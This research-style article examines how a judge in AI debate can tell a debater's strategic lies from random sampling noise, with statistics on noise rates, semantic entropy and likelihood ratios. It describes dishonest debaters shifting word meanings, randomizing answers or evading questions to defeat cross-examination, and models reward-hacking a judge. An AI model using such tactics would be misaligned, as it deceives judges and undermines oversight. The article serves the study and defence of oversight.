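# Telling strategic inconsistency from sampling noise when questioning language models

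## Cross-examination in debate and why a contradiction is ambiguous

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions their supervisors could not answer unaided. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model, picks the winner. Cross-examination adds a way to catch a debater that gives inconsistent answers. The opponent questions separate copies of the debater, which cannot communicate with each other, and shows their answers to the judge. If two answers contradict each other, the debater may be lying. But language models choose their words partly at random, so an honest model also contradicts itself sometimes, and the judge has to tell the two cases apart.

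### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, because an honest debater wins by exposing a single flaw in the opponent's case.

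Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The two players, both programs, saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. The honest player won considerably more often when the liar had to name its false label at the start. In the six-pixel version, it won 88.9% of games under that rule and 74.4% when the liar could change its label. With four pixels, it won 85.2% and 59.7%.

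Developers can also use debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments in which models learned to solve mathematics problems with a language model as judge. A model trained against the judge alone learned to fool it, so the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding an opponent that criticized each solution recovered about 45% of the gap between that peak and the peak accuracy of training on the true answers. The opponent wrote critiques and did not question copies, but the experiments still show why a judge's mistakes matter in training, where each verdict becomes a reward.

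### The iceberg and the shifting claim

A liar can evade more easily in free-form text than in a game of pixels. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI, describes debates between people over short physics puzzles, with one side honest and the other defending a wrong answer. The dishonest side dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. Tighter rules, which broke each argument into small claims and capped its length at 250 characters, exposed a subtler problem. Nobody can say exactly what they mean in so little space, so the judge cannot penalize vagueness itself, and a dishonest debater can decide afterwards what a vague phrase meant.

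Barnes and colleagues give the example of an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The argument is ambiguous about whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow, because the ice is taking up room that the air took up before. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater defends the first step with one meaning and the second step with the other, and so never has to defend both steps under the same meaning. Honest debaters tried explaining the switch to the judge, but the researchers found that this did not work reliably,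 even for a notion as familiar as volume.

Cross-examination tests for the switch directly. The questioner picks an earlier statement and writes a question of at most 200 characters about it. A frozen copy of the debater, restored to the moment just after it made the statement, answers the question. In the iceberg example, the questioner asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it must answer with no information about which step the opponent plans to attack.

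This puts a dishonest debater in a dilemma. If it commits to one meaning, the honest side can attack whichever step of the argument fails under that meaning. If its copies give different answers, the honest side can show the judge the inconsistency. The debater could refuse to answer, but this is a poor way out. The questioner can rephrase the question and then quote the refusal as evasion, and the debater cannot easily rely later on a claim it would not affirm under questioning. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the mechanism.

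The same idea has a mathematical version. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a very long computation, whose intermediate states are too large for the judge to read. A liar can describe the halfway state vaguely, so that the honest side cannot say which half contains the mistake. Copies of the liar frozen at the start of the game must reveal that state one bit at a time. If they favour a particular value for every bit, those values specify a single state, and the honest side can use it to find a faulty step. In complexity theory, this extends debate from PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

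### The rule for a debater caught lying

Barnes and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads, so a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that they lied. Barnes and colleagues grant that the assumption may be false, but argue that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, the best way to play is to be honest, whatever the judge does when both sides lie. The rule also makes judging easier, because spotting a lie takes less skill than weighing two whole arguments about physics.

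A contradiction counts as compelling evidence only if honest debaters seldom produce one. The mathematical argument already treats the copies' answers as random. It refers to the answer a copy gives more than half the time, and the honest side repeats a question until the contradictory answer turns up. Repeated questioning works just as well on an honest debater whose answers vary. In the comments under the writeup, a reader considered a variant in which any difference between two copies immediately loses the debate. The reader pointed out that the questioner could ask something so abstruse, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, that two honest copies would quite likely disagree.

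Current theory already includes randomness. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a version of cross-examination with an "oracle" that stands for human judgement or some other outside source of answers. Asking the oracle the same question twice gives two independent random replies.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next and turns the scores into probabilities. A random draw then picks one token, with the likelier ones coming up more often, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the top scorers. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

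$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Temperature changes how often two copies of a model disagree, even though the model's scores, and in that sense its opinion, stay the same. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "ice" a probability of 90% and "both" 10%. Two copies that answer independently will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). At a temperature of 2, the odds fall from nine to one to three to one, and the copies disagree 37.5% of the time. At 0.5, the odds rise to 81 to one, and they disagree about 2.4% of the time.

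Measurements on real models follow this pattern, in which a model can contradict itself more without becoming less accurate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model's agreement with itself fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. Its accuracy stayed within about a point of 37% until the temperature passed roughly 1.6, when some of its output became malformed.

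Setting the temperature to zero makes the model take the top-scoring token every time. In the tests in *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), this removed all variation in accuracy between runs. But a questioner cannot always rely on this setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that some models accept a temperature value but ignore it without raising an error, and DeepSeek documents this behavior for its reasoning model.

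Most answers are also far longer than one word. A model that reasons before it replies may sample thousands of tokens first, and an early one can send the reasoning down a different path and change the conclusion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked several models the same questions at least 30 times each and separated errors due to a consistent bias towards the wrong answer from errors due to variation between runs. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of error that came from variation, even among attempts at the same question. Debaters reason at length about hard questions, so a relatively large share of their errors comes from variation between runs.

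### Four sources of contradiction

Sampling noise is the variation that comes from these random draws alone. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, put 270 requests for security advice to five models, ten times each. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude Opus 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored 9 or more out of 10 for quality, and the model had no evident reason to give one rather than the other. The commercial models could search the web, so different search results may account for some of the variation. Consistency was not a sign of quality either, since Llama 4 answered the most prompts consistently but had the lowest average score of the five.

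A model can contradict itself when a question is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. For example, a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads might say yes both when asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air and when asked whether it leaves out the air. One reader of the 2020 writeup suggested randomly reversing yes-or-no questions to catch a debater whose copies coordinate by always answering "yes", but an honest model that tends to say "yes" would fail the same check.

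It is hard to tell from existing counts how common such flips are. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats of a prompt with altered versions, both at temperature zero. When the prompt changed, the share of distinct outputs rose from about 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from about 0.09 to 0.27 for a small Llama model. But these figures count any difference in the text, so "dog" and "canine" would count as two outputs. They show that wording affects the output, but not how often it produces a contradiction.

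Copies of a debater may also contradict each other because the model does not know the answer. If it has no idea which of two leaking pipes squirts water farther, one copy may name the left pipe and another the right. Random sampling again produces the difference, but here the probabilities are spread out because the model does not know, and a lower temperature would only make it repeat one guess. Inconsistency tends to go with error, though not reliably. On 100 questions in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy was 35.9 percentage points higher on the tasks it handled consistently than on the rest. In the same work, Llama 3.1 70B was less consistent on yes-or-no comparisons than on questions that chain several facts together (62.4% against 76.6%), yet it got more of the comparisons right.

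Cross-examination is meant to expose strategic inconsistency, where a debater's answer changes depending on what would help it. Under attack over the overflowing tub, the dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, while its frozen copy, unaware of the attack, says that it means only the ice. Strategy is less able to cause contradictions between two copies frozen at the same moment, because the same question in the same context gives both copies the same probabilities. It can still cause them if the wording of the questions reveals which step the questioner has in view. It can also cause them if the debater hadn't settled on a meaning when it told the original lie, so that each copy has to pick one. A debater might even mix its answers on purpose to weaken the dilemma.

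### What one pair of answers leaves open

Suppose the judge reads two quotations from copies of one debater. "The iceberg" means only the ice in the first, but both the ice and the air in the second. An honest debater that means only the ice nine times out of ten could produce this pair by chance. So could an honest debater that took a small change in the question as a hint, an honest debater that never worked out the physics and guessed, or a liar with no fixed meaning. The quotations would be identical in all four cases. The cases differ in how probable each answer was in each context, and the judge has only two samples from those probabilities.

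The content of a question can make random variation in a model's answers look deliberate. Hägele and colleagues report a series of replies by Claude Sonnet 4 to a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, taken from a set of tests for traits such as a survival instinct. The model switches between options A and B on almost every attempt. Someone who saw only one A and one B might well suspect that the model was hiding a wish to stay switched on, but the whole series makes random variation seem more likely. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it illustrates an extreme case and is weak evidence about typical questions.

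The judge therefore has to infer the probabilities behind a few answers. The first step is to estimate how often an honest model would contradict itself on this kind of question. The second is to estimate how much likelier a dishonest model would be to produce the pair of answers shown, given that the rules let a questioner ask about ten times and choose which answer to show. If suspicion remains, further questions can test whether the answers change to suit the debater's interest. A judge who controls the procedure can also rerun a copy of the debater with the same random draws, ask for probabilities instead of a single answer, or make the debater commit to those probabilities before it learns how they will be used. A dishonest debater may adapt to each of these measures, for example by deliberately randomizing its answers. The judge must also decide how much disagreement to forgive, and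 in training that decision affects how the debaters learn to behave.

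## Measuring how often an honest model contradicts itself

Whoever runs the debate can estimate how often an honest model contradicts itself by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. This takes some care, because two answers in different words may mean the same thing, and a rate measured for one wording of the question may not hold for another.

### Counting the answers to one question

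The first step is to hold constant everything that affects the model's probabilities: the wording of the question, the text before it, the temperature and the provider that runs the model. The provider matters because the same model can behave differently on different providers. *The Quine Test* (2026) gave one version of a model, served by two providers, a series of choices between two short options. The model's majority answers at the two providers agreed only 92.5% of the time.

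The next step is to draw *n* independent answers and group the ones that mean the same. If *k* answers fall outside the largest group, the estimated noise rate is *k*/*n*. With few draws this estimate can be far off, so it needs an interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples. Writing $\hat p$ for *k*/*n*, and setting $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

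If one answer in ten differs from the rest, the estimate is 10% and the interval runs from 2% to 40%. The simpler textbook interval, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, would run from −9% to 29%, even though a rate cannot be negative. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs in code evaluation, cites a position paper in which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn against this assumption when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

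More draws narrow the interval, but slowly. When ten answers in a hundred differ, it runs from 6% to 17%. When all the answers are identical, the noise rate could still be as high as 28% after ten draws, 11% after 30, and about 4% after 100.

Small samples also make an unsettled model look steadier than it is, because whichever group of answers is largest in the sample is taken as the model's usual answer. A model that gives each of two answers with equal probability has a noise rate of 50%, but in ten draws the smaller group holds only about 38% of the answers on average.

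### Grouping answers by meaning

Exact matching would treat "only the ice" and "just the ice itself" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely known method for avoiding this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect what they call "confabulations", wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C in one run and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D in the next.

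The method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same reply to a question about France's capital. A language model judges whether one answer entails another. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

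Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls into group *c*. If token probabilities are available, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. Otherwise, it uses the share of sampled answers in the group, which worked about as well in the experiments.

Suppose ten frozen copies answer the question of what "the iceberg" means. Seven say that it means only the ice, two say the ice and the air inside it, and one says only the part below the waterline. The semantic entropy is

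$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

Ten answers with one meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten meanings would give about 2.30. The estimated noise rate in the example is 30%. If the three stray answers all agreed with each other, the noise rate would stay the same but the entropy would fall to 0.61. Entropy therefore depends on how the stray answers are spread, while the noise rate is easier for a judge to interpret.

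Farquhar and colleagues tested whether high entropy predicts wrong answers, using ten answers per question. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy scored 0.790, while entropy computed from the exact word sequences scored 0.691. The models, which included LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now old, but the method needs only repeated answers and a way to compare their meanings.

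Semantic entropy mostly detects ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the answer tends to guess differently each time. A debater that repeats the same lie ten times has an entropy of zero, just like an honest debater that knows the truth. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address models that mislead systematically, but they suggest extending it with rephrased questions, as a form of cross-examination for debate.

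The entailment test also needs adjusting before it can count contradictions. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers give 1998 as the launch date of a television service and others give 1 October 1998. The second date entails the first but not the reverse, so the method puts them in separate groups, even though both can be true. For cross-examination, the model that compares answers should instead decide whether each pair is incompatible. Their prompt already offers "contradiction" as one of three verdicts, along with "entailment" and "neutral".

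### From a noise rate to a pair of answers

A judge usually sees two answers, and a pair has two chances to include an unusual one. On a yes-or-no question with noise rate *p*, two independent copies disagree if the first gives the usual answer and the second does not, or the other way round. The probability is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

Two copies disagree 3.9% of the time at a noise rate of 2%, 9.5% at 5%, and 42% at 30%. When the noise rate is low, the disagreement rate is almost double it, so a model whose individual answers seem quite steady can still produce a fair number of conflicting pairs.

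With more than two incompatible meanings, the probability that two answers disagree is $1 - \sum_c P(c)^2$. For the ten iceberg answers, this formula gives 46%. Comparing the actual pairs is better. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 23, or 51%, disagree. The formula gives a lower figure because it in effect compares each answer with itself as well. Counting distinct pairs removes this error and avoids having to decide which answer is the usual one.

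### Separating wording from sampling

An opponent in cross-examination may ask the same question in different words, so the baseline has to include rewordings that keep the meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) accepted a paraphrase only if its vocabulary differed enough from the original's, one language model judged that it asked for exactly the same information, and another found that each version entailed the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The remaining pairs matter to a judge because a model that changes its answer when the question's meaning has changed isn't contradicting itself.

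The next step is to draw several answers for each wording and count them separately. Suppose a model says yes half the time across two wordings of a question. It might say yes 50% of the time to each, or 98% of the time to one and 2% to the other. The pooled counts would look the same. But in the first case, two copies of the model would disagree 50% of the time whether they got the same wording or different ones. In the second, they would disagree 3.9% of the time with the same wording and 96% with different wordings.

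A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two sources. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses it to divide the variation in test scores into differences between questions and random variation on each question. It works equally well with wordings in place of questions. If $q_w$ is the probability of a yes under wording *w*, and $\bar q$ is its average over the wordings, then

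$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \operatorname{mean}_w\big[q_w(1-q_w)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_w(q_w)$$

The first term on the right is sampling noise and the second is wording sensitivity. In the example, the total is 0.25 for both models. The model that answers yes to each wording half the time has sampling noise of 0.25 and no wording sensitivity. The other model has sampling noise of about 0.02 and wording sensitivity of about 0.23.

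With only ten draws per wording, the share of yes answers will differ between wordings by chance, even if the underlying probabilities are equal. This inflates the estimate of the second term, wording sensitivity. To correct for it, the analyst should subtract the variation expected by chance, which is the sampling noise divided by the number of draws per wording.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured both kinds of noise by putting ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models. To measure sampling noise, they asked each question ten times in a single wording. To measure wording noise, they used 30 versions of the instructions, varying the tone and the description of the person the model should answer as. The sum of the two standard deviations was larger than the spread between models for 49 of 117 usable combinations of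 model and question, or 42%. These figures are not contradiction rates, since moving from 6 to 7 on a ten-point scale is hardly a contradiction, and answering as a "world citizen" is a slightly different task. They recorded no sampling noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only because they ran it at deterministic settings.

The relative effects of the prompt and random variation depend on what the researcher measures. For creative writing tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt and 11% to random variation within a model. For fluency, the prompt accounted for 4% and random variation for 34%. Most of the remainder came from the choice of model.

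### How often models change their answers

Faghih and colleagues asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions, each in several wordings. They ran the models without random sampling, so almost all the variation came from wording, though small numerical differences between runs can remain. The table gives the share of questions on which a model's answers to the different wordings did not all receive the same grade. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are factual tests, while GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematical.

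| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 35% | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 8% | 41% | 48% | 27% |

Average accuracy hid most of this movement, because answers that became wrong offset answers that became right. On TruthfulQA, one small Qwen model had the same accuracy on the original questions as by majority vote over all the wordings, yet its original and majority answers received different grades on 23% of the questions.

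The grades are only a rough guide to contradictions. The factual tests graded answers as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a model that declined to answer one wording and answered another counts as inconsistent even though it didn't contradict itself. Two incompatible wrong answers are both graded "incorrect", so they count as consistent. This probably explains why the smallest Qwen model appears so consistent on SimpleQA, where it got none of the original questions right. The measure also becomes stricter as the number of wordings grows. A judge would need the rate for pairs of answers, which must be lower than these figures for the same set of grades.

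Newer models are more reliable on simple tasks, but they still make occasional errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, their average score fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

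Arithmetic explains some of that fall. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time, so a lower score on the stricter test does not mean that the variants confused the models. The variants may also change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, as *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains, so a wrong answer to one variant need not contradict a right answer to another.

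The choice of questions also raised the error rate. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a text debate might never require it. The exam shows that the best models still vary on easy tasks, but its 86% should not serve as a noise rate for debate.

Other tests found very little sensitivity to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whose interests models put first in difficult choices, used one model to rewrite the prompts and two others to check the rewrites. On the 262 prompts that remained, with four answers to each version, four models showed no statistically reliable overall shift. That result is an average, so changes to individual answers could have cancelled out, as they did for Faghih and colleagues. *Beyond Prompt-Induced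 Lies* (2025), a study of deception, examined individual answers to rephrased yes-or-no questions. Strong models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, answered almost entirely yes or almost entirely no, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split.

### Why one noise rate is not enough

A model's average noise rate can be badly wrong for a particular question, so a single measurement may not apply to every debate. Suppose a model has a noise rate of 2% on 19 questions out of 20 and 30% on the twentieth. Its average is 3.4%, which would imply that two copies disagree about 6.6% of the time. They would actually disagree 3.9% of the time on the steady questions and 42% on the unsteady one. Over many debates, the unsteady questions would produce more than a third of the honest contradictions despite being only a twentieth of the questions. An opponent looking for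 contradictions would also seek out those questions.

Difficulty is one reason for such differences. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) ran 161 questions about scientific images three times on each model. The best performer, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered only 103 of them (64%) correctly in all three runs. Models that solved similar numbers of questions at least once in three attempts differed widely in how consistently they solved them. Better models may still be inconsistent on the hardest questions. In tests of Qwen 3 models of different sizes, Hägele and colleagues found that random variation made up a smaller share of the errors on easy questions as the models grew. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy.

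How often a model contradicts itself also depends on the form of the question. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with people who answer surveys. One of its models, Scout, repeated its answers about 93% of the time, yet it contradicted itself on about 21% of personality items that state opposite things. Repeating questions would have missed most of this inconsistency. Scout answered paraphrased questions consistently about 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for people, and eight other models did so every time. Reversing the order of the options on a question about attention to politics had no effect on Scout, but it cut the share of one answer by 10.6 percentage points for a Mistral model. A baseline should therefore include reversed questions for yes-or-no formats and reordered options for multiple choice.

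Longer reasoning can reduce the number of random errors a model makes while increasing their share of all its errors. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models changed their answers less across wordings when they reasoned at length before answering. In tests by Hägele and colleagues, the random share of the error grew with the length of reasoning. To see how both can be true, suppose reasoning cuts a model's errors from 40 to 10 per 100 answers, and the random errors among them from 10 to 5. The random share then doubles from 25% to 50%, while the number of random errors halves. A judge needs to know the number of random errors, and should measure it at the length of reasoning that the debaters use.

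### Finding a model known to be honest

All these methods measure how much a model's answers vary, whether or not the model is honest. If the judge measured the baseline while a debater was arguing dishonestly, the allowance for honest noise would include the debater's evasions.

A trusted model's rate of self-contradiction is a poor guide to another model's rate on individual questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) examined whether models are uncertain about the same multiple-choice questions. The rank correlations between small models' uncertainty averaged from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on the test, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Across all pairs of models, the average was close to zero or below it on most tests. The honest answers should therefore come from the same model as the debater, since a question that is hard for one model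 may be easy for another.

Developers can get a better estimate of how often an honest model contradicts itself by running practice debates on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. They assign the model to defend the correct answer, freeze copies of it after its statements, and question the copies as an opponent would. This keeps the model, the kind of context and the pressure from an opponent the same as in a real debate. However, questions with known answers may be easier than the ones people want debate to settle, which would make the baseline too low. Developers can reduce this difference by choosing problems that took experts a long time and by matching the practice questions to the real ones in format and length of reasoning. They should also check the model's statements, since it can defend a true conclusion with a false argument.

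A baseline that is easier to obtain is the same model outside any debate, answering a neutral user who has no stake in the result. The judge can then ask the exact question in dispute. But removing the debate also removes the earlier text, including the debater's own statements, which may have made one answer much more likely. A neutral prompt also doesn't guarantee honesty. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* investigated deception on harmless prompts that didn't instruct the models to lie. Answers to neutral prompts are more useful in a separate test, which compares them with the debater's answers under pressure, than as the only baseline.

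Whichever source they use, developers should report the spread of noise rates across questions as well as the average. The interval around that average should also allow for related questions, because a model that contradicts itself on one wording is more likely to do so on another. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the researchers computed intervals for the exam by resampling whole families of prompts 10,000 times. In a debate baseline, the unit to resample is the original question with all its paraphrases and repeats. A thousand answers to ten questions can give a precise noise rate for those ten, but they provide only ten examples of what honest debaters do on questions in general.

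## How far one exposed contradiction should move the judge

A contradiction is evidence of lying only if liars contradict themselves more often than honest debaters do. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the contradiction if the debater is lying by the probability of seeing it if the debater is honest. Both probabilities depend on how many answers the questioner collected before choosing which ones to show.

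### Weighing one pair of answers

At a noise rate of 5%, two honest copies disagree 9.5% of the time. Suppose a liar's copies disagree 60% of the time. If the questioner asks exactly two copies and their answers conflict, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{contradiction}\mid\text{lying})}{P(\text{contradiction}\mid\text{honest})}=\frac{0.60}{0.095}\approx 6.3$$

The judge multiplies this ratio by the prior odds that the debater is lying. In debate, even odds are a natural starting point, because Barnes and colleagues tell the judge that exactly one of the two debaters is trying to be truthful. Even odds then become 6.3 to one, or a probability of about 86% (6.3/7.3) that the debater is lying.

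A judge who is 86% sure will be wrong about one time in seven. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time. To be 90% sure from a single contradiction, the judge needs a ratio of 9, which for this liar requires a noise rate below about 3.5%.

The starting odds matter a great deal. If an overseer outside a debate believes that one model in ten is lying, the same contradiction raises the probability that this model is lying to only 41%. The question's noise rate matters too. The judge should be 94% sure the model is lying if that rate is 2%, but only 59% sure if it is 30%.

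The 60% rate assumed for the liar is high. On a yes-or-no question, two copies in the same context can disagree at most half the time, even if the liar picks its answers by coin toss. A rate of 60% needs at least three incompatible meanings. The iceberg argument could have that many. Barnes and colleagues point out that "the displacement due to the iceberg" might refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, to the volume below the waterline or to the water that the weight pushes aside, or even to displaced air.

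### A contradiction picked from ten answers

The rules of cross-examination let the questioner ask about ten times and show the judge only the answer it prefers. This helps catch a liar who gives the incriminating answer only 20% of the time, since a single question will usually miss that answer, but ten will turn it up 89% of the time. But ten questions will also turn up an honest debater's rare slips.

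An honest debater avoids a contradiction only if all ten answers agree. At a noise rate of 5%, they are all the usual answer with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 59.9%, and all the unusual one with a probability too small to matter. The chance of at least one contradiction is therefore

$$1-0.95^{10}-0.05^{10}\approx 0.40$$

Suppose the liar gives one answer 60% of the time and each of four others 10% of the time. Two of its copies then disagree 60% of the time, as before ($1-0.6^2-4\times0.1^2$). In ten draws it contradicts itself more than 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5, and even odds become about 71%. The same calculation gives the following results for other numbers of draws.

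| Answers drawn | Honest debater contradicts itself | Liar contradicts itself | Likelihood ratio | Probability of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 60% | 6.3 | 86% |
| 3 | 14% | 78% | 5.5 | 85% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | almost 100% | 1.6 | 61% |

The quotations could be the same in every row. A judge who sees two conflicting answers and does not know that the questioner collected eight more will be 86% sure but should be only 71% sure. If the questioner may continue until a contradiction appears, the contradiction should not move the judge at all, because any debater whose answers are noisy will eventually produce one. At 5% noise, this takes about 20 questions on average.

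A questioner can also find a contradiction by trying many questions. If it asks two copies about each of ten different points, an honest debater with 5% noise on each will contradict itself at least once 63% of the time. A liar who is evasive about one point and behaves like an honest debater on the other nine will contradict itself at least once 84% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.3, which raises the judge's probability that the debater is lying from 50% to 57%. So the judge needs to know both how many questions the questioner tried and how many times it asked each one.

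### Showing every answer and questioning both sides

The most informative remedy is to show the judge all the answers. With the same two debaters as before, if *k* of the ten answers depart from the usual one, the likelihood ratio is approximately

$$\left(\frac{0.40}{0.05}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.60}{0.95}\right)^{10-k}$$

When one answer in ten is out of line, this ratio is 0.13, which favors honesty by almost eight to one, because the liar in the example would rarely be so consistent. Two stray answers favor lying by 1.6 to one, three by about 20 to one, and four by 260 to one. So the pair of quotations that seemed to make lying 86% likely can be evidence of honesty once the judge sees the other eight answers. These figures depend on how inconsistent the liar is assumed to be, but with the complete count the judge can at least test that assumption against other kinds of liar.

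If the judge has no time to read ten answers, the rules can fix the number of draws in advance. If the questioner draws two answers and shows both, the ratio stays at 6.3. A fixed limit of ten draws is worse if the questioner can choose which to show, but the judge can still use the ratio of 2.5 from the table. The system that runs the copies should count the draws, since a dishonest questioner has a reason to understate the number.

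Another remedy is to question both debaters equally, with the same number of draws and questions of similar difficulty. The judge then also learns from the debater that did not contradict itself. Suppose each side faces two draws and only one debater contradicts itself. The probability of this is 0.60 × 0.905 if that debater is the liar and 0.095 × 0.40 if it is the honest one. The ratio is about 14, so the judge can be 93% sure that the debater who contradicted itself is the liar. With ten draws each, the ratio rises to about 245, even if both sides choose what to show, because the liar in the example almost never gets through ten draws without a contradiction. However, about 40% of the time both debaters will contradict themselves, and the judge will learn nothing.

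The figure of 245 depends heavily on the assumption that a liar gets through ten questions without a contradiction only 0.6% of the time. If some liars can stay consistent indefinitely, a clean record no longer shows that a debater is honest, and a contradiction in the other debater's answers should move the judge far less.

### Questions chosen to split honest copies

Besides repeating a question, a dishonest questioner can look for one on which honest copies are likely to disagree. A reader raised this objection in the comments under the 2020 writeup, using the example of a falling tree that nobody hears. If an honest model answers a yes-or-no question at random, two copies disagree half the time and ten almost always include a contradiction. A liar would contradict itself no more often than that, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A judge who applied the usual 5% noise rate would mistake the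 contradiction for strong evidence.

The reader was responding to a rule that Barnes and colleagues proposed for human debaters, who cannot be copied. Each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If debater A suspects that B has changed what they meant to suit the argument, B's partner reads the debate only up to the earlier point and answers the same question. A's partner then sees the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from B's partner. If the guess is correct, A's side wins the debate. In the reader's variant, there is no guess, and A wins whenever the two answers differ.

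One reply defended the guess because a person can ignore differences in wording that don't matter to the argument. That solves the problem of synonyms, but two honest copies that give opposite answers about the tree still disagree. The guess also helps with these disagreements. If honest answers differ at random, nothing in them reveals which partner had read the later debate, so A's partner can only guess. But a random guess is still right half the time, and another reader pointed out that a team expecting to lose would take those odds. The rule would need to make a baseless challenge much less likely to succeed. Requiring at least nine correct guesses out of ten fresh pairs, for example, would cut the chance to about 1%. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the rule.

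The same reply also argued for open questions over yes-or-no ones. In a word-guessing game, a player can keep switching to a new secret word as long as it fits the answers given so far. Yes-or-no questions may never reveal this, but asking a partner to name the word from the player's notes would. Open questions help catch a liar with no fixed meaning because they give its copies more ways to disagree. They don't protect an honest debater from a question with no settled answer, and may make things worse by giving its copies more ways to disagree too.

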